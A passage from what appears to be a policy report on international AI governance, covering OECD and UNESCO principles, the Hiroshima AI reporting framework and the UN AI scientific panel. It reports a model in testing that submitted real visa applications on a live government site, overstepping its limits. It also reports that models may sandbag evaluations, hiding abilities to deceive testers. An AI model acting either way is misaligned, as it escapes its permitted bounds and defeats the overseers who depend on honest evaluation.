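| Effect | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | As OECD 2023 | "may influence", otherwise as OECD 2023 |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Different systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | As OECD 2019 | As OECD 2023 |
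| Adaptiveness | None | Different systems vary in it after deployment | A system "may exhibit" it after deployment | As OECD 2023 |

The Council of Europe's definition of an AI system is almost a copy of the OECD's revised one. The EU's definition combines the revised text with the OECD's 2019 wording on autonomy, which the OECD had just dropped because readers might think it described a single system whose autonomy changes over time.

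The EU also moved the clause on autonomy into the test for whether something is an AI system. In the OECD's and the Council of Europe's definitions, autonomy appears in a separate sentence about how AI systems differ. A company can therefore argue that its product falls outside the AI Act by disputing its autonomy, a kind of dispute the OECD never had to draft for.

The OECD (2024), in a report to its Council, correctly cites both texts as having adopted its updated definition, but wording also seems to have passed from the EU to the OECD. The European Commission's proposal for the Act, published in April 2021, took "human-defined objectives" from the OECD and included "content" among the outputs. The OECD added "content" two and a half years later. By then its members knew how the definition would be used, and Digital Watch's *OECD’s updated AI definition paves the way for EU’s comprehensive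 AI regulation* describes the revision as made in anticipation of its use in the EU law. EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the Act a month after the OECD's Council adopted the revision.

The OECD definition certainly made its way into law, but the Secretariat's part in writing it is much less clear. The main additions in the 2023 revision, input and inference, had been in the experts' description four years earlier, so the revision partly restored what the Council had cut. National officials approved each version. Many of the governments that accepted the definition at the OECD also negotiated in Brussels and Strasbourg, and they had an obvious reason to reuse words they had already cleared. The Secretariat provided a forum that had a definition ready when legislators needed one.

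### The revision of 2024

The OECD Council had asked for a report on the Recommendation within five years. The digital committee prepared the report through its working party, whose delegates answered a questionnaire in December 2023. The delegates found the text "fit for purpose overall" but in need of updating, and the Council adopted revisions on 3 May 2024.

Several of the revisions to the OECD principles respond to generative AI. The principles now cover misinformation, disinformation, and the misuse of AI systems or their use for unintended purposes. AI actors should disclose a system's capabilities and limitations and, where feasible and useful, the sources of its data. The revised text also refers to environmental sustainability, which had become more important since 2019. It includes a recommendation that governments make their AI policies work together, because there were now so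 many. In January 2024 the OECD's database held 1,020 AI policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions.

A provision on controllability also returned. If a system risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways, people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission it. The provision applies "as appropriate", and the text does not specify who decides what is appropriate.

The change to the lifecycle, though minor, shows more about how staff work gets into a standard. The 2019 version had two levels, with several activities nested inside the first phase. The committee's report recommended a single list of stages, partly because the OECD's own classification framework and the US standards institute, NIST, already used one. An OECD framework had thus become common usage before governments changed the Recommendation to match it. This fits Barnett and Finnemore's account of how an organisation's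 vocabulary comes to seem like the natural way to describe a subject.

### UNESCO's route

UNESCO's member states asked for a text in November 2019. The Director-General appointed a regionally balanced group of 24 independent experts in March 2020. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021) describes how the experts worked online because of the pandemic and had a first version after about six weeks. Unlike the OECD's group, they wrote the draft Recommendation themselves.

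UNESCO consulted on its draft Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence from June to August 2020. The public consultation drew more than 800 responses, and UNESCO also held meetings in every region. According to UNESCO (2020), experts from 155 countries took part, as did Google, Facebook and Microsoft.

Other UN agencies sent a joint contribution to UNESCO's expert group. The UN System Chief Executives Board's *Input to the UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group* shows that UNESCO led the group that drafted it, so UNESCO's staff helped write the advice that UNESCO's experts received. Gabriela Ramos, the UNESCO official in charge of the Recommendation, moderated the meeting that discussed the contribution. She had joined UNESCO that year from the OECD, where she was chief of staff.

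The experts revised their text, and it went to governments in September. Only 48 of the 193 member states sent comments by the end of the year. The Secretariat spent January and February 2021 working these comments into the draft.

Negotiations began in April, and 102 member states took part over the whole process. The United States, which was outside UNESCO at the time, attended as an observer. Five days of talks covered only a small part of the draft. The chair, Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait, had persuaded governments to discuss only amendments that mattered greatly to them, concerned the substance and did not reopen settled points. Even so, governments still had more than 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs to work through in the informal talks that followed. Those talks took just over 40 hours, or about eight minutes per amendment.

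The rapporteur recorded who objected to what, so it is possible to see which governments lost:

- Russia and Iran wanted a provision on open data to refer to national legislation. A large majority refused, arguing that the Recommendation was non-binding and that everyone understood national law would apply.
- Japan thought it too early to rule out legal personality for AI systems. The others kept the provision that AI systems should not have it.
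- Singapore worried about a provision that transparency may require sharing code or datasets where AI threatens human rights. It wanted to know with whom. The provision stayed, and Singapore's question went into the report.
- Some governments objected to new rights that are not in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They succeeded in part, and access to information is no longer called a right in the text.

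Russia won one general point, a statement that states apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis". Delegates then decided not to weaken the wording on companies much, partly because they had just added this statement. This is direct evidence for the trade-off between form and content that Guzman and Meyer describe.

Staff also defended the text during the meeting. Russia complained that the section on monitoring put too much emphasis on evaluation, which it said was not UNESCO's job. At the meeting's request, Ramos replied that developing practical tools and methods was part of UNESCO's mandate. The provisions stayed in, with a clarification that UNESCO would work with "interested Member States". By Ege and colleagues' test, this looks like at least partial influence, since an official defended a position and the text largely matches it. But many governments were making the same argument,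 and the provisions would probably have stayed in without her.

On 24 November 2021 the General Conference adopted the Recommendation by acclamation, without a vote.

### What each route gained and lost

| | OECD | UNESCO |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate to adoption | 12 months | 24 months |
| Experts | 55, of whom 31 sat in national delegations | 24, independent and balanced by region |
| Negotiation among governments | At most six weeks, in a committee of 36 members | Two sessions and 12 days of informal talks, with 102 states |
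| States adopting | 42 | 193 |
| Public record of objections | None in the official history | Named governments and their positions |

The OECD worked quickly and produced a short text that others could copy, and its definition of AI was the most important part for them. UNESCO's drafters declined to fix a single definition because the technology would outgrow it, and negotiators deleted the word "technical" from a description of AI systems to cover as many systems as possible. This was reasonable for an ethical text, but it left legislators without a definition they could adopt.

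UNESCO's text has wider reach than the OECD's principles and draws on a broader range of ideas. Its paragraph on living in peaceful and interconnected societies draws on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which a person is a person through other people. The OECD's principles have no equivalent. UNESCO's wording is also sharper, even though 193 states agreed to it, compared with 42 for the OECD's. It includes a line against social scoring, which civil society groups had sought from the OECD without success. States may have accepted sharper wording partly because UNESCO's text is voluntary, but the OECD's is voluntary too. OECD members may also take more care over what they accept because they expect other members to ask what they have done about a Recommendation.

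Nearly all states adopted the UNESCO text, but fewer helped shape it. About 90 of the states that adopted it took no part in the negotiations, and three-quarters sent no written comments. The United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, had no vote.

One objection to the OECD's process is that its experts came mainly from rich states and large firms. The participant list supports the point about states. Of the 23 national delegations, all but those of Mexico, Russia and Türkiye came from high-income countries, and none came from Africa, South America or South Asia. All four invited university experts worked at Harvard or MIT. Perset conceded in Berlin that regions such as Africa "have not been closely involved in the process yet". None of the six non-members that accepted the Recommendation in May 2019 had a delegation in the group. The three non-members with delegations were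 Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

The evidence about firms is weaker. Nine of the 55 people listed came from companies or AI laboratories, including IBM, Microsoft, DeepMind and OpenAI, while only six came from trade unions and civil society. But government delegations outnumbered the companies by more than three to one. The list can't show how far companies had already persuaded those governments.

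Poorer countries had no vote in the OECD committee or the Council, yet the experts' description of an AI system set the terms for later texts that reach well beyond the OECD's members. The usual reply, that experts only advise and governments decide, is therefore a poor answer to concerns about these countries, though it is a good answer to concerns about companies, which had no vote either. Under the current terms of reference, the Secretariat must strive for regional balance in its expert groups. But OECD members may nominate experts as a matter of course, whereas a partner country must wait for an invitation from the co-chairs and the Secretariat.

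## How voluntary principles are monitored: indicators, reviews and company reports

Neither the OECD nor UNESCO can fine a government or take it to court for ignoring an AI Recommendation it has accepted. Their staff can collect and publish information about what governments and companies are doing so that others can compare them. A minister may dislike seeing a neighbouring country ahead, campaigners can quote a government's published promises back to it, and officials can copy a policy that seems to work elsewhere. These effects depend on information about conduct, but much of what the two organisations collect is about plans.

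### What governments submit

The OECD's main tool for following up with states is its database of national AI policies, now called the OECD.AI Policy Navigator. Contact points in national governments supply much of the content, which ranges from strategies and laws to research grants and advisory councils. In January 2024 the database held about 15 initiatives per jurisdiction. The number of initiatives is a poor measure of compliance because entering one programme as five initiatives raises a government's count, and governments have little reason to update an entry after they stop funding a strategy.

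OECD staff also write reports on how governments are implementing the Recommendation. The 2021 and 2023 reports group national policies by theme and describe examples, so a ministry planning an AI skills programme can see how others designed theirs. The reports do more to help governments that want to act than to pressure those that don't. The delegates' favourable verdict in the 2024 review covered the Recommendation's text, not whether their own governments had followed it.

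The OECD.AI Index is meant to assess countries' progress in implementing the Recommendation. An index is better than a database for applying peer pressure, because a minister who would never read a long report will notice a score below a neighbouring country's. Research spending, computing capacity and training places are easy to count, and they correspond fairly well to the Recommendation's five requests to governments. The five principles are much harder to score, since they concern the behaviour of thousands of developers and users. A country could do well on an index of things that are easy to count by publishing a strategy and buying a supercomputer, even if its police used an AI system whose results nobody could challenge.

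According to the OECD, priorities for ministers from the countries in GPAI, the AI partnership it hosts, include wider policy tracking and live data on computing capacity and investment. Live data would make staff less dependent on what governments choose to submit, but a country's computing capacity doesn't show whether it uses AI responsibly.

UNESCO's counterpart is a voluntary readiness assessment. It covers five areas: law and regulation, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technology and infrastructure. A local expert or research body usually gathers the answers, working with the government and UNESCO staff, and the result is a country report with recommendations. UNESCO does not use the assessments to rank countries, so they rely little on peer comparison. They are meant to help a government find gaps in its laws and institutions, ideally before it writes its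 AI strategy. Biermann and Siebenhüner call this kind of help executive influence.

A state can be ready to follow UNESCO's Recommendation without complying with it. It can have a data protection law, capable regulators and good universities and still use AI for mass surveillance, which the Recommendation opposes. A government that expects an awkward finding can also decline to take part in an assessment. UNESCO's constitution provides for member states to report on what they have done about its recommendations, but governments write those reports themselves.

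### Counting incidents in the news

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find news stories about events in which AI caused harm (incidents) or could plausibly have done so (hazards). The bank MUFG (2026), citing the monitor, reports that incidents rose from roughly 50 a month in 2020 to nearly 500 a month in early 2026.

The number of incidents in the news depends on how many occur and what share of them journalists report. If 1,000 incidents occurred every month, but the press covered 5 per cent of them in 2020 and 50 per cent in 2026, the monitor would show the same rise from 50 to 500. The true number has surely risen as more people use AI, but the monitor can't show by how much.

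A monitor that relies on the news also misses incidents that companies have not disclosed. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in October, so a news-based monitor could not have recorded it before then.

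GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of other recent incidents only through independent researchers, government evaluators and disclosures by the companies involved. These incidents occurred at frontier developers, where governments most want information. The monitor is useful as an archive of precedents and a measure of press attention, but it is weak evidence of trends in the safety of frontier models. A government that wants better evidence has to get it from the developers.

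### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

The G7's 2023 code of conduct lists 11 actions for developers of advanced AI but includes no way to check whether developers take them. They should assess and reduce risks before and after release, publish their systems' capabilities and limits, share information on incidents, adopt governance policies and invest in security. They should also label AI-generated content where feasible, fund safety research, work on global problems such as climate change, support technical standards, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

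In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, G7 ministers committed to developing a way to monitor the code with the OECD's help. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the G7's digital working group urged the OECD to find suitable mechanisms. OECD staff worked with a task force that included companies, tested a questionnaire in mid-2024 and launched it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The governments chose the task but left most of the design to the Secretariat and the people it consulted, including some who would complete the questionnaire.

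The first version had 39 questions in seven sections:

1. Identifying and evaluating risks
2. Managing risks and securing information
3. Publishing information about advanced AI systems
4. Governance within the organisation and handling of incidents
5. Showing users which content is AI-generated
6. Research on safety and on risks to society
7. Benefits to people and the world

Most answers were free text with no set length. The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* (Hiroshima AI Process) estimates that the whole form takes three to four hours. That is five or six minutes a question, which is enough to paste in an existing policy but hardly enough to explain how that policy works in practice.

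A company submits its answers online and attests that they are accurate to the best of its knowledge. It must be based in an OECD or GPAI member country or in another state that adheres to the OECD Recommendation. China meets none of these conditions, so DeepSeek and Alibaba cannot report from their home country.

### What the OECD checks

According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the Secretariat checks that an organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. Staff may privately ask for further information, but they do not assess the substance of the report. The OECD then publishes the full text and lists the organisation and its logo under the "HAIP Brand".

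The OECD warns on the page where it publishes the reports that the brand is not an endorsement or a certificate of compliance with the code. A company's customers are more likely to see the logo than to read that page.

The OECD may delist an organisation that does not report for over a year, gives inaccurate information or acts inconsistently with its report. Staff do not check the substance of reports, so they would have to learn of an inaccuracy from a journalist, a researcher or a whistleblower. The one-year deadline is easier to apply. Amazon's only report dates from 31 October 2025, so under these terms the OECD could have delisted it from November 2026.

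### Nineteen, 31 and 56

The OECD received 19 reports by the end of April 2025 and had published 25 by the end of that year. It published 31 under version 2.0 of the framework on 2 October 2026 and four more in November. Sixteen of the 31 came from organisations that had reported in 2025. Nine organisations that reported in 2025 had not reported again by the end of November 2026.

The figure of 56 companies that circulated in May 2026 counts the organisations that had pledged to complete a report, which the OECD (2026) listed when it launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework on 28 May. IT-Online's *OECD launches streamlined Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026) correctly wrote that more than 50 had "pledged", but companies were less careful. The Canadian software firm OpenText (2026) announced on 29 May that it had "today joined" the framework, but the OECD published OpenText's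 report four months later. By the end of November, 21 of the 56 had reported. The other ten reports published in October came from organisations that were not on the pledge list, including Anthropic.

For the larger model developers, the position at the end of November 2026 was:

| Developer | Report in 2025 | Pledge in May 2026 | Report under version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, 10 pages | No | Yes |
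| OpenAI | Yes, 30 pages | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes, 28 pages | Almost certainly | Almost certainly |
| Microsoft | Yes, 60 pages | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes, 23 pages | Yes | No |
| Cohere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral | No | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | No | No |
| xAI | No | No | No |

The total number of reports is a poor measure of coverage, the share of frontier AI development that falls under an agreement. The 31 reports include ones from a Korean preparatory school, the Paris transport operator and several small consultancies. Of the 15 newcomers in October, only Cohere is a well-known developer of large models. Reports from Meta and xAI would add only two to the total but would increase coverage by more than all 15 newcomers did.

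The newcomers show how governments can recruit participants. Nine of the 15 are French, whereas no French organisation reported in 2025. France held the G7 presidency in 2026, and the OECD launched version 2.0 at a business event in Paris. Nine of the 25 reports in 2025 came from Japan, which started the Hiroshima Process. Companies seem to take part when a government they deal with cares about the framework, and no comparable government interest has brought in Meta or xAI.

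### What version 2.0 changed

Organisations now state at the start of the form whether they develop models, develop applications or only use AI, and can then focus on the questions recommended for their role. Many questions combine tick boxes with space for an explanation. *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, an article in the trade magazine Alliancy, called the first year's results modest and described the simpler form as an attempt to attract small firms.

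The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* is more specific than the old form on several points that matter for frontier models. Developers can tick a box to show that they require extra safeguards when a model passes set capability thresholds, for example for dangerous autonomy or help with biological weapons. They must explain how they decide when a severe risk is "unreasonable". New items cover AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, and the risks of several agents interacting.

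Tick boxes make answers easier to count, but each tick carries little information. One box in the security section is for restricting a system's internet access during tests. A developer could honestly tick it whether it restricts access in nearly all its tests or in a few. In the visa case, a model in testing reached a live government website, and a reader could not have known from a tick whether that could happen.

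### What the OECD found in the reports

The OECD (2025) published its analysis of the first round that September. It found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Some were also using AI tools to understand how their models behave. These findings rest on what organisations report, which the OECD had no means of comparing with what they do. The analysis covered 20 reports, although *Inside AI risk management* (OECD, 2026) says it covered all 25 from 2025. The other five arrived after the analysis was published.

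Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, found that the reports varied widely, partly because the form had little structure, and that companies often cited EU legislation as an influence on their approach. Companies may therefore have adopted some of the practices they report under the voluntary code to prepare for binding law, in which case the reports would make the code seem more effective than it is.

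Version 2.0 has already produced figures on agents that the first version could not. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), 26 of the 31 organisations build or use agents. Twenty of those 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 describe how they handle agents when managing risk over a system's lifetime. Only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach as well as the model.

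The last figure is the most useful because an agent's potential for harm depends heavily on what it can access. Giving a text-only model a browser, for example, lets it submit forms to a government website. Organisations have good reason to mention good practice, so the low number probably reflects a real gap, though some may do such assessments and not have thought to describe them. The figure of 20 may overstate good practice, since a company can report a "practice" without showing how thorough it is. The remaining six organisations that work with agents report no specific practice for identifying the risks of agents, even though the form prompts them for one.

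### One answer, read closely

The first question on the 2025 form was how an organisation defines and classifies AI risks, "such as unreasonable risks". OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gives one of the fuller answers.

OpenAI refers to its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy under which it rates how capable a model is in several areas of risk. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize associated risks" before OpenAI releases a model rated "High" or continues developing one rated "Critical". More generally, OpenAI weighs the likelihood and impact of each risk, then decides whether the risk is acceptable, must be reduced or is unacceptable. It lists eight kinds of risk to which it pays particular attention, from privacy to help with cyber and biological attacks.

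Readers learn from this answer that OpenAI has a written policy, that the policy is supposed to constrain development as well as release, and which dangers the company had in mind in April 2025. This is useful because if OpenAI later continued developing a model it had rated "Critical" without such safeguards, anyone could cite the answer against it.

OpenAI does not say in its report where "High" begins, which models had reached it, who decides that safeguards are sufficient, or whether the policy had ever delayed or stopped a model. It defines an unacceptable risk as one "above tolerance", which is nearly circular unless the company also explains its tolerance. Some of the missing detail is in the Preparedness Framework itself, but a reader who has to consult it gains little from the report.

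Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI makes claims that outsiders can check. It says that more than 100 external testers, speaking 45 languages, looked for faults in its GPT-4o model before launch, and that the research groups METR and Apollo tested its o1 model. These groups can confirm or deny this. The answer on risk classification contains no claim that outsiders could check in this way.

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same question with one sentence referring the reader to a section of the company's own Transparency Hub. Most of its other answers do the same. This passes the Secretariat's checks because Anthropic has answered the question. The hub may well contain more than OpenAI's answer does. But Anthropic can change the hub at any time, so a reader in 2027 will have trouble finding out what the company said in 2025, and readers cannot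 compare the two answers side by side on the OECD's site.

### What outsiders found

The most thorough independent study is *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two Washington research organisations. The study draws on the 24 reports submitted by late November 2025, a survey of 110 people who work on AI, and interviews with companies, civil society groups and designers of the framework.

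They found the answers informative but mostly general and hard to verify. Organisations described tests without giving error rates or other results, and often did not distinguish current practices from plans. This was partly because of the form, which included questions such as "does your organisation do X?" that could be answered with a yes and a description of a policy. Thirteen organisations wrote about company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models, so even careful readers had trouble comparing the answers.

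Bogen and colleagues also found that some of the companies best able to give detailed answers gave less detail. Developers of foundation models, the large models on which others build products, face intense scrutiny and have plenty of published material, and some relied heavily on links to it. Smaller organisations with less to link to tended to write out their answers. The page counts in the study's annex only partly fit this pattern. Anthropic's report had 10 pages and the report from MGOIT, a Romanian firm with fewer than ten employees, had 22, but Microsoft's was the longest at 60.

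Companies helped design the framework, but fewer than half of the 17 organisations in its task force had submitted a report. About half of the people surveyed had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. This limited awareness is a problem for a system that relies on publicity, because a company has little to fear from a weak report if its customers never read it.

Researchers at the University of Tokyo, whose work Bogen and colleagues summarise, interviewed 11 of the participating organisations and held a consultation. Their proposal to rank or score the reports met objections. These had some merit, because a score based on unverified answers would reward good writing, but scoring would also have made it easy to see which organisations were behind.

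### Whether unverified reports are worth having

Critics object that the companies are assessing themselves. Each company chooses what to disclose, nobody checks it, and those that complete the form get a logo. Bogen and colleagues found small firms that mixed substance with promotion. OpenText described the framework as a way to "demonstrate alignment" with the G7 code before the OECD had published any of its report. On this view, the reports are worse than nothing because a government that does not want to regulate can cite them as evidence of oversight, even though nobody outside the companies has tested their models.

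Supporters reply that disclosure must come before verification. An auditor needs a claim to audit, and a regulator needs to know what companies already do before deciding what to require. In the OECD blog post *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* (2026), Paula Goldman of Salesforce argues that countries' differing definitions of risk and transparency are a major obstacle to responsible use, and that companies need a common language. Salesforce has reported twice and helped shape version 2.0, so it is hardly neutral, but her point about language is sound. If regulators in several countries adopted the form's categories, a company could submit much the same document to all of them.

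Reporting may also change the companies that do it. According to *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, participants found the process useful for building their own capacity and coordination. Bogen and colleagues mention clearer responsibilities and the discovery of gaps. These benefits are plausible for a firm that has never written down who handles an AI incident, but much less so for Anthropic or OpenAI, which had published risk policies before the framework existed.

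For the supporters' argument to succeed, the reports still have to become comparable, and someone has to use them. Version 2.0 has made them more comparable. The chair's statement from the G7 digital ministers' meeting of October 2026 names the framework among existing work to build on, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*. This expresses an intention to use the framework, which is still some way from a regulator relying on a report.

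Participants' incentives are a bigger difficulty. Bogen and colleagues point out that companies may resist closer comparison if it would expose them as weaker than their rivals. A voluntary framework depends on these companies, so it can't easily move from disclosure to verification against their wishes. The OECD has so far put more effort into attracting new participants than into testing what existing ones report. Disclosure can prepare the way for regulation, as supporters argue, but a government would probably have to require verification.

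Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies state which parts of a report outsiders have audited, who did the work, when, and what they found. This improvement would not need a government. The new form partly addresses it with boxes for independent testing and the involvement of national AI safety institutes, but a ticked box doesn't identify the testers or their findings. If companies had to name the testers, readers could at least ask them, even if the Secretariat still didn't examine the substance of the reports.

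## International scientific panels and evaluation networks on AI

Governments have appointed panels of scientists to assess the research on AI and set up public institutes to test models, so they do not have to rely on companies' own reports to learn how dangerous frontier models are. The panels are based on the idea that governments should agree on the facts before they negotiate rules. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, argue that countries increasingly need a common understanding of what AI systems can do and what risks they carry.

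Shared facts can settle only part of a dispute. Suppose two governments disagree over whether developers should have outsiders test how much their models could help with cyberattacks. If one opposes testing because it thinks the models add little to what hackers can already do, good evidence may change its mind. But if it accepts the danger and cares more about getting models to market quickly, evidence won't resolve the disagreement.

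### The climate panel's bargain

The usual model for an international scientific panel on AI is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies founded in 1988. Scientists write its long assessments from published research. Governments help choose the questions, comment on drafts and then meet to approve a short summary for policymakers line by line. A sentence goes in only if no government objects, though the scientists attend and can resist wording that contradicts the underlying chapters.

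Line-by-line approval makes governments more likely to accept the IPCC's findings. A government that has approved a sentence about the causes of warming will find it awkward to dispute that sentence in treaty negotiations. But governments can also use the procedure to remove what they dislike. In Berlin in 2014 they removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, although the material stayed in the longer report. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, call line-by-line approval the IPCC's sharpest independence problem.

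The IPCC process is also slow. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, puts a cycle at six to seven years and adds that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. An AI assessment that took six years would describe models no longer in use.

According to Oweke, any such body faces a dilemma, because heavy government involvement damages its scientific credibility, while complete isolation from governments produces findings that policymakers ignore. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise in which experts would draft an annual report and a separate advisory council could review it and add footnotes, so that objectors could record their dissent without rewriting the scientists' text. The panel the UN eventually created has no such council.

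### The Global Partnership on AI

In December 2018, Canada and France announced an International Panel on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The United States resisted, and the plan became the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which began work in June 2020 with 15 members, including the United States.

GPAI's experts published project reports on subjects such as data governance and the future of work, but no regular assessment of the state of AI. One reason may be that there were no negotiations for their findings to inform, whereas the IPCC's reports inform talks under a climate treaty. The OECD already hosted GPAI's secretariat when the two combined their work in July 2024 (OECD, 2024). GPAI's members now work on AI policy within the OECD, and the UN has taken up GPAI's original ambition.

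### How the UN panel came about

In 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, appointed an advisory body on AI. Its recommendations included an international scientific panel, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. Governments committed to the panel in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, so the United States did not formally object at that stage. The resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a yearly meeting of governments to discuss the panel's findings.

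Oweke took part in UN negotiations on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries. By his account, the bloc wanted governments to have a loose supervisory link to the panel and more say in nominating its members. Richer countries fiercely opposed giving governments any way to influence it. Nearly everyone agreed on keeping technology companies at a distance. Governments also wanted to protect the panel from the UN itself, because UN agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donor funding, and some lobby governments to favour them over others.

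The negotiators could not agree on detailed operating principles for the UN's AI panel, so they adopted a vague resolution. The panel's leadership, two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs, has to write its rules of procedure, whereas at the IPCC a plenary of all member states sets them. This gives the panel's scientists more freedom than IPCC scientists have, but it leaves them without rules that governments have already accepted.

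The panel's task is to summarise existing research in an annual report that should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. It can also issue shorter thematic briefs. The resolution confines the panel to the non-military domain, so it leaves out autonomous weapons. The panel interprets this limit as also excluding the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies in military contexts. This omission will matter to governments worried about frontier models, since developers themselves test for dangers that include help with biological weapons.

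### The vote of 117 to 2

More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated. Three UN bodies screened them: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency; UNESCO; and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), part of the UN Secretariat. Guterres then proposed 40 names.

Such appointments often pass without a vote, but the United States asked for one. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the 193 members did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

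The US delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN not to regulate or stifle the technology. The news agency AP reported two further objections, that authoritarian governments might influence such bodies and that the selection had not been transparent. (The vote was one expression of a wider American refusal to accept international governance of AI.)

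The panel cannot regulate anything, and its mandate does not even let it recommend a policy, so the complaint about regulation is wrong. The complaint about selection has more merit. Three UN offices and the Secretary-General reduced 2,600 candidates to 40, and the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so a government could not reject one person without rejecting everyone. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, whom its delegate linked to a large state-owned bank, so it abstained.

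The 40 members come from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two each, and eight members are from Africa, which had no delegation in the expert group behind the OECD's principles. Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology company. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

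Even the panel's supporters wanted different things from it. The British delegate asked members to agree on procedures for handling evidence and disagreement, and to publish them. The Chinese delegate asked members to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack AI skills and infrastructure, as a "core issue".

### Staff and money

Governments intended the UN's role to be administrative, and Oweke writes that they were unwilling to entrust the panel's secretariat to ODET, but ODET coordinates it. The first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists 21 secretariat staff: nine from ODET, nine rapporteurs from other parts of the UN, and three from the United Nations University who helped edit and draft.

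Those three answer to the panel on the content of its texts and to their university only on administrative matters. This is a sensible response to the worry that whoever drafts a text will shape its content. The other 18 have no such separation, and several of the rapporteurs come from agencies with their own AI programmes. The secretariat's role is officially "enabling", but it includes substantive support whenever the panel asks for it. The panel is likely to ask, since its 40 scientists meet mostly online.

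The same offices are also involved at every stage. ITU, ODET and UNESCO screened the candidates and supply two-thirds of the panel's staff. They and the Secretary-General's executive office form the secretariat of the Global Dialogue, according to the United Nations (2026). This does not show that staff have altered a finding, and the panel says the UN neither reviews nor approves its work. But an outsider who suspected influence would have many points in the process to check.

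The panel's donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. Its secretariat acknowledges that the panel could not have done its work without these donors. Tucker and colleagues complain that the panel names its donors without giving the amounts or conditions of their donations, and that it has published no declarations of its members' interests. They stress that these omissions are not evidence of capture. They want itemised disclosure, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, and pooled contributions in place of national donations.

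Funding from the UN's regular budget would look more neutral than donations, but it would expose the panel to the UN's cash shortage and to the United States, which owes the UN the most money and voted against the panel's membership. Pooled donations avoid both problems if more than three governments contribute.

### The preliminary report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. According to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, the central warning is that current safeguards are not keeping pace with AI's capabilities.

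The report's case for this is largely that it is hard to measure what AI models can do. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Models can memorise the answers to public tests. Some can tell when they are being tested and might deliberately score badly to hide a dangerous ability. Models' abilities have also grown quickly. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026.

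A second theme is the concentration of AI capacity in a few countries. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15 per cent. In 2025, US institutions produced 59 notable models, Chinese institutions 35, and institutions in all other countries 13. Most governments, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model, and 118 countries take no part in the main discussions on AI governance.

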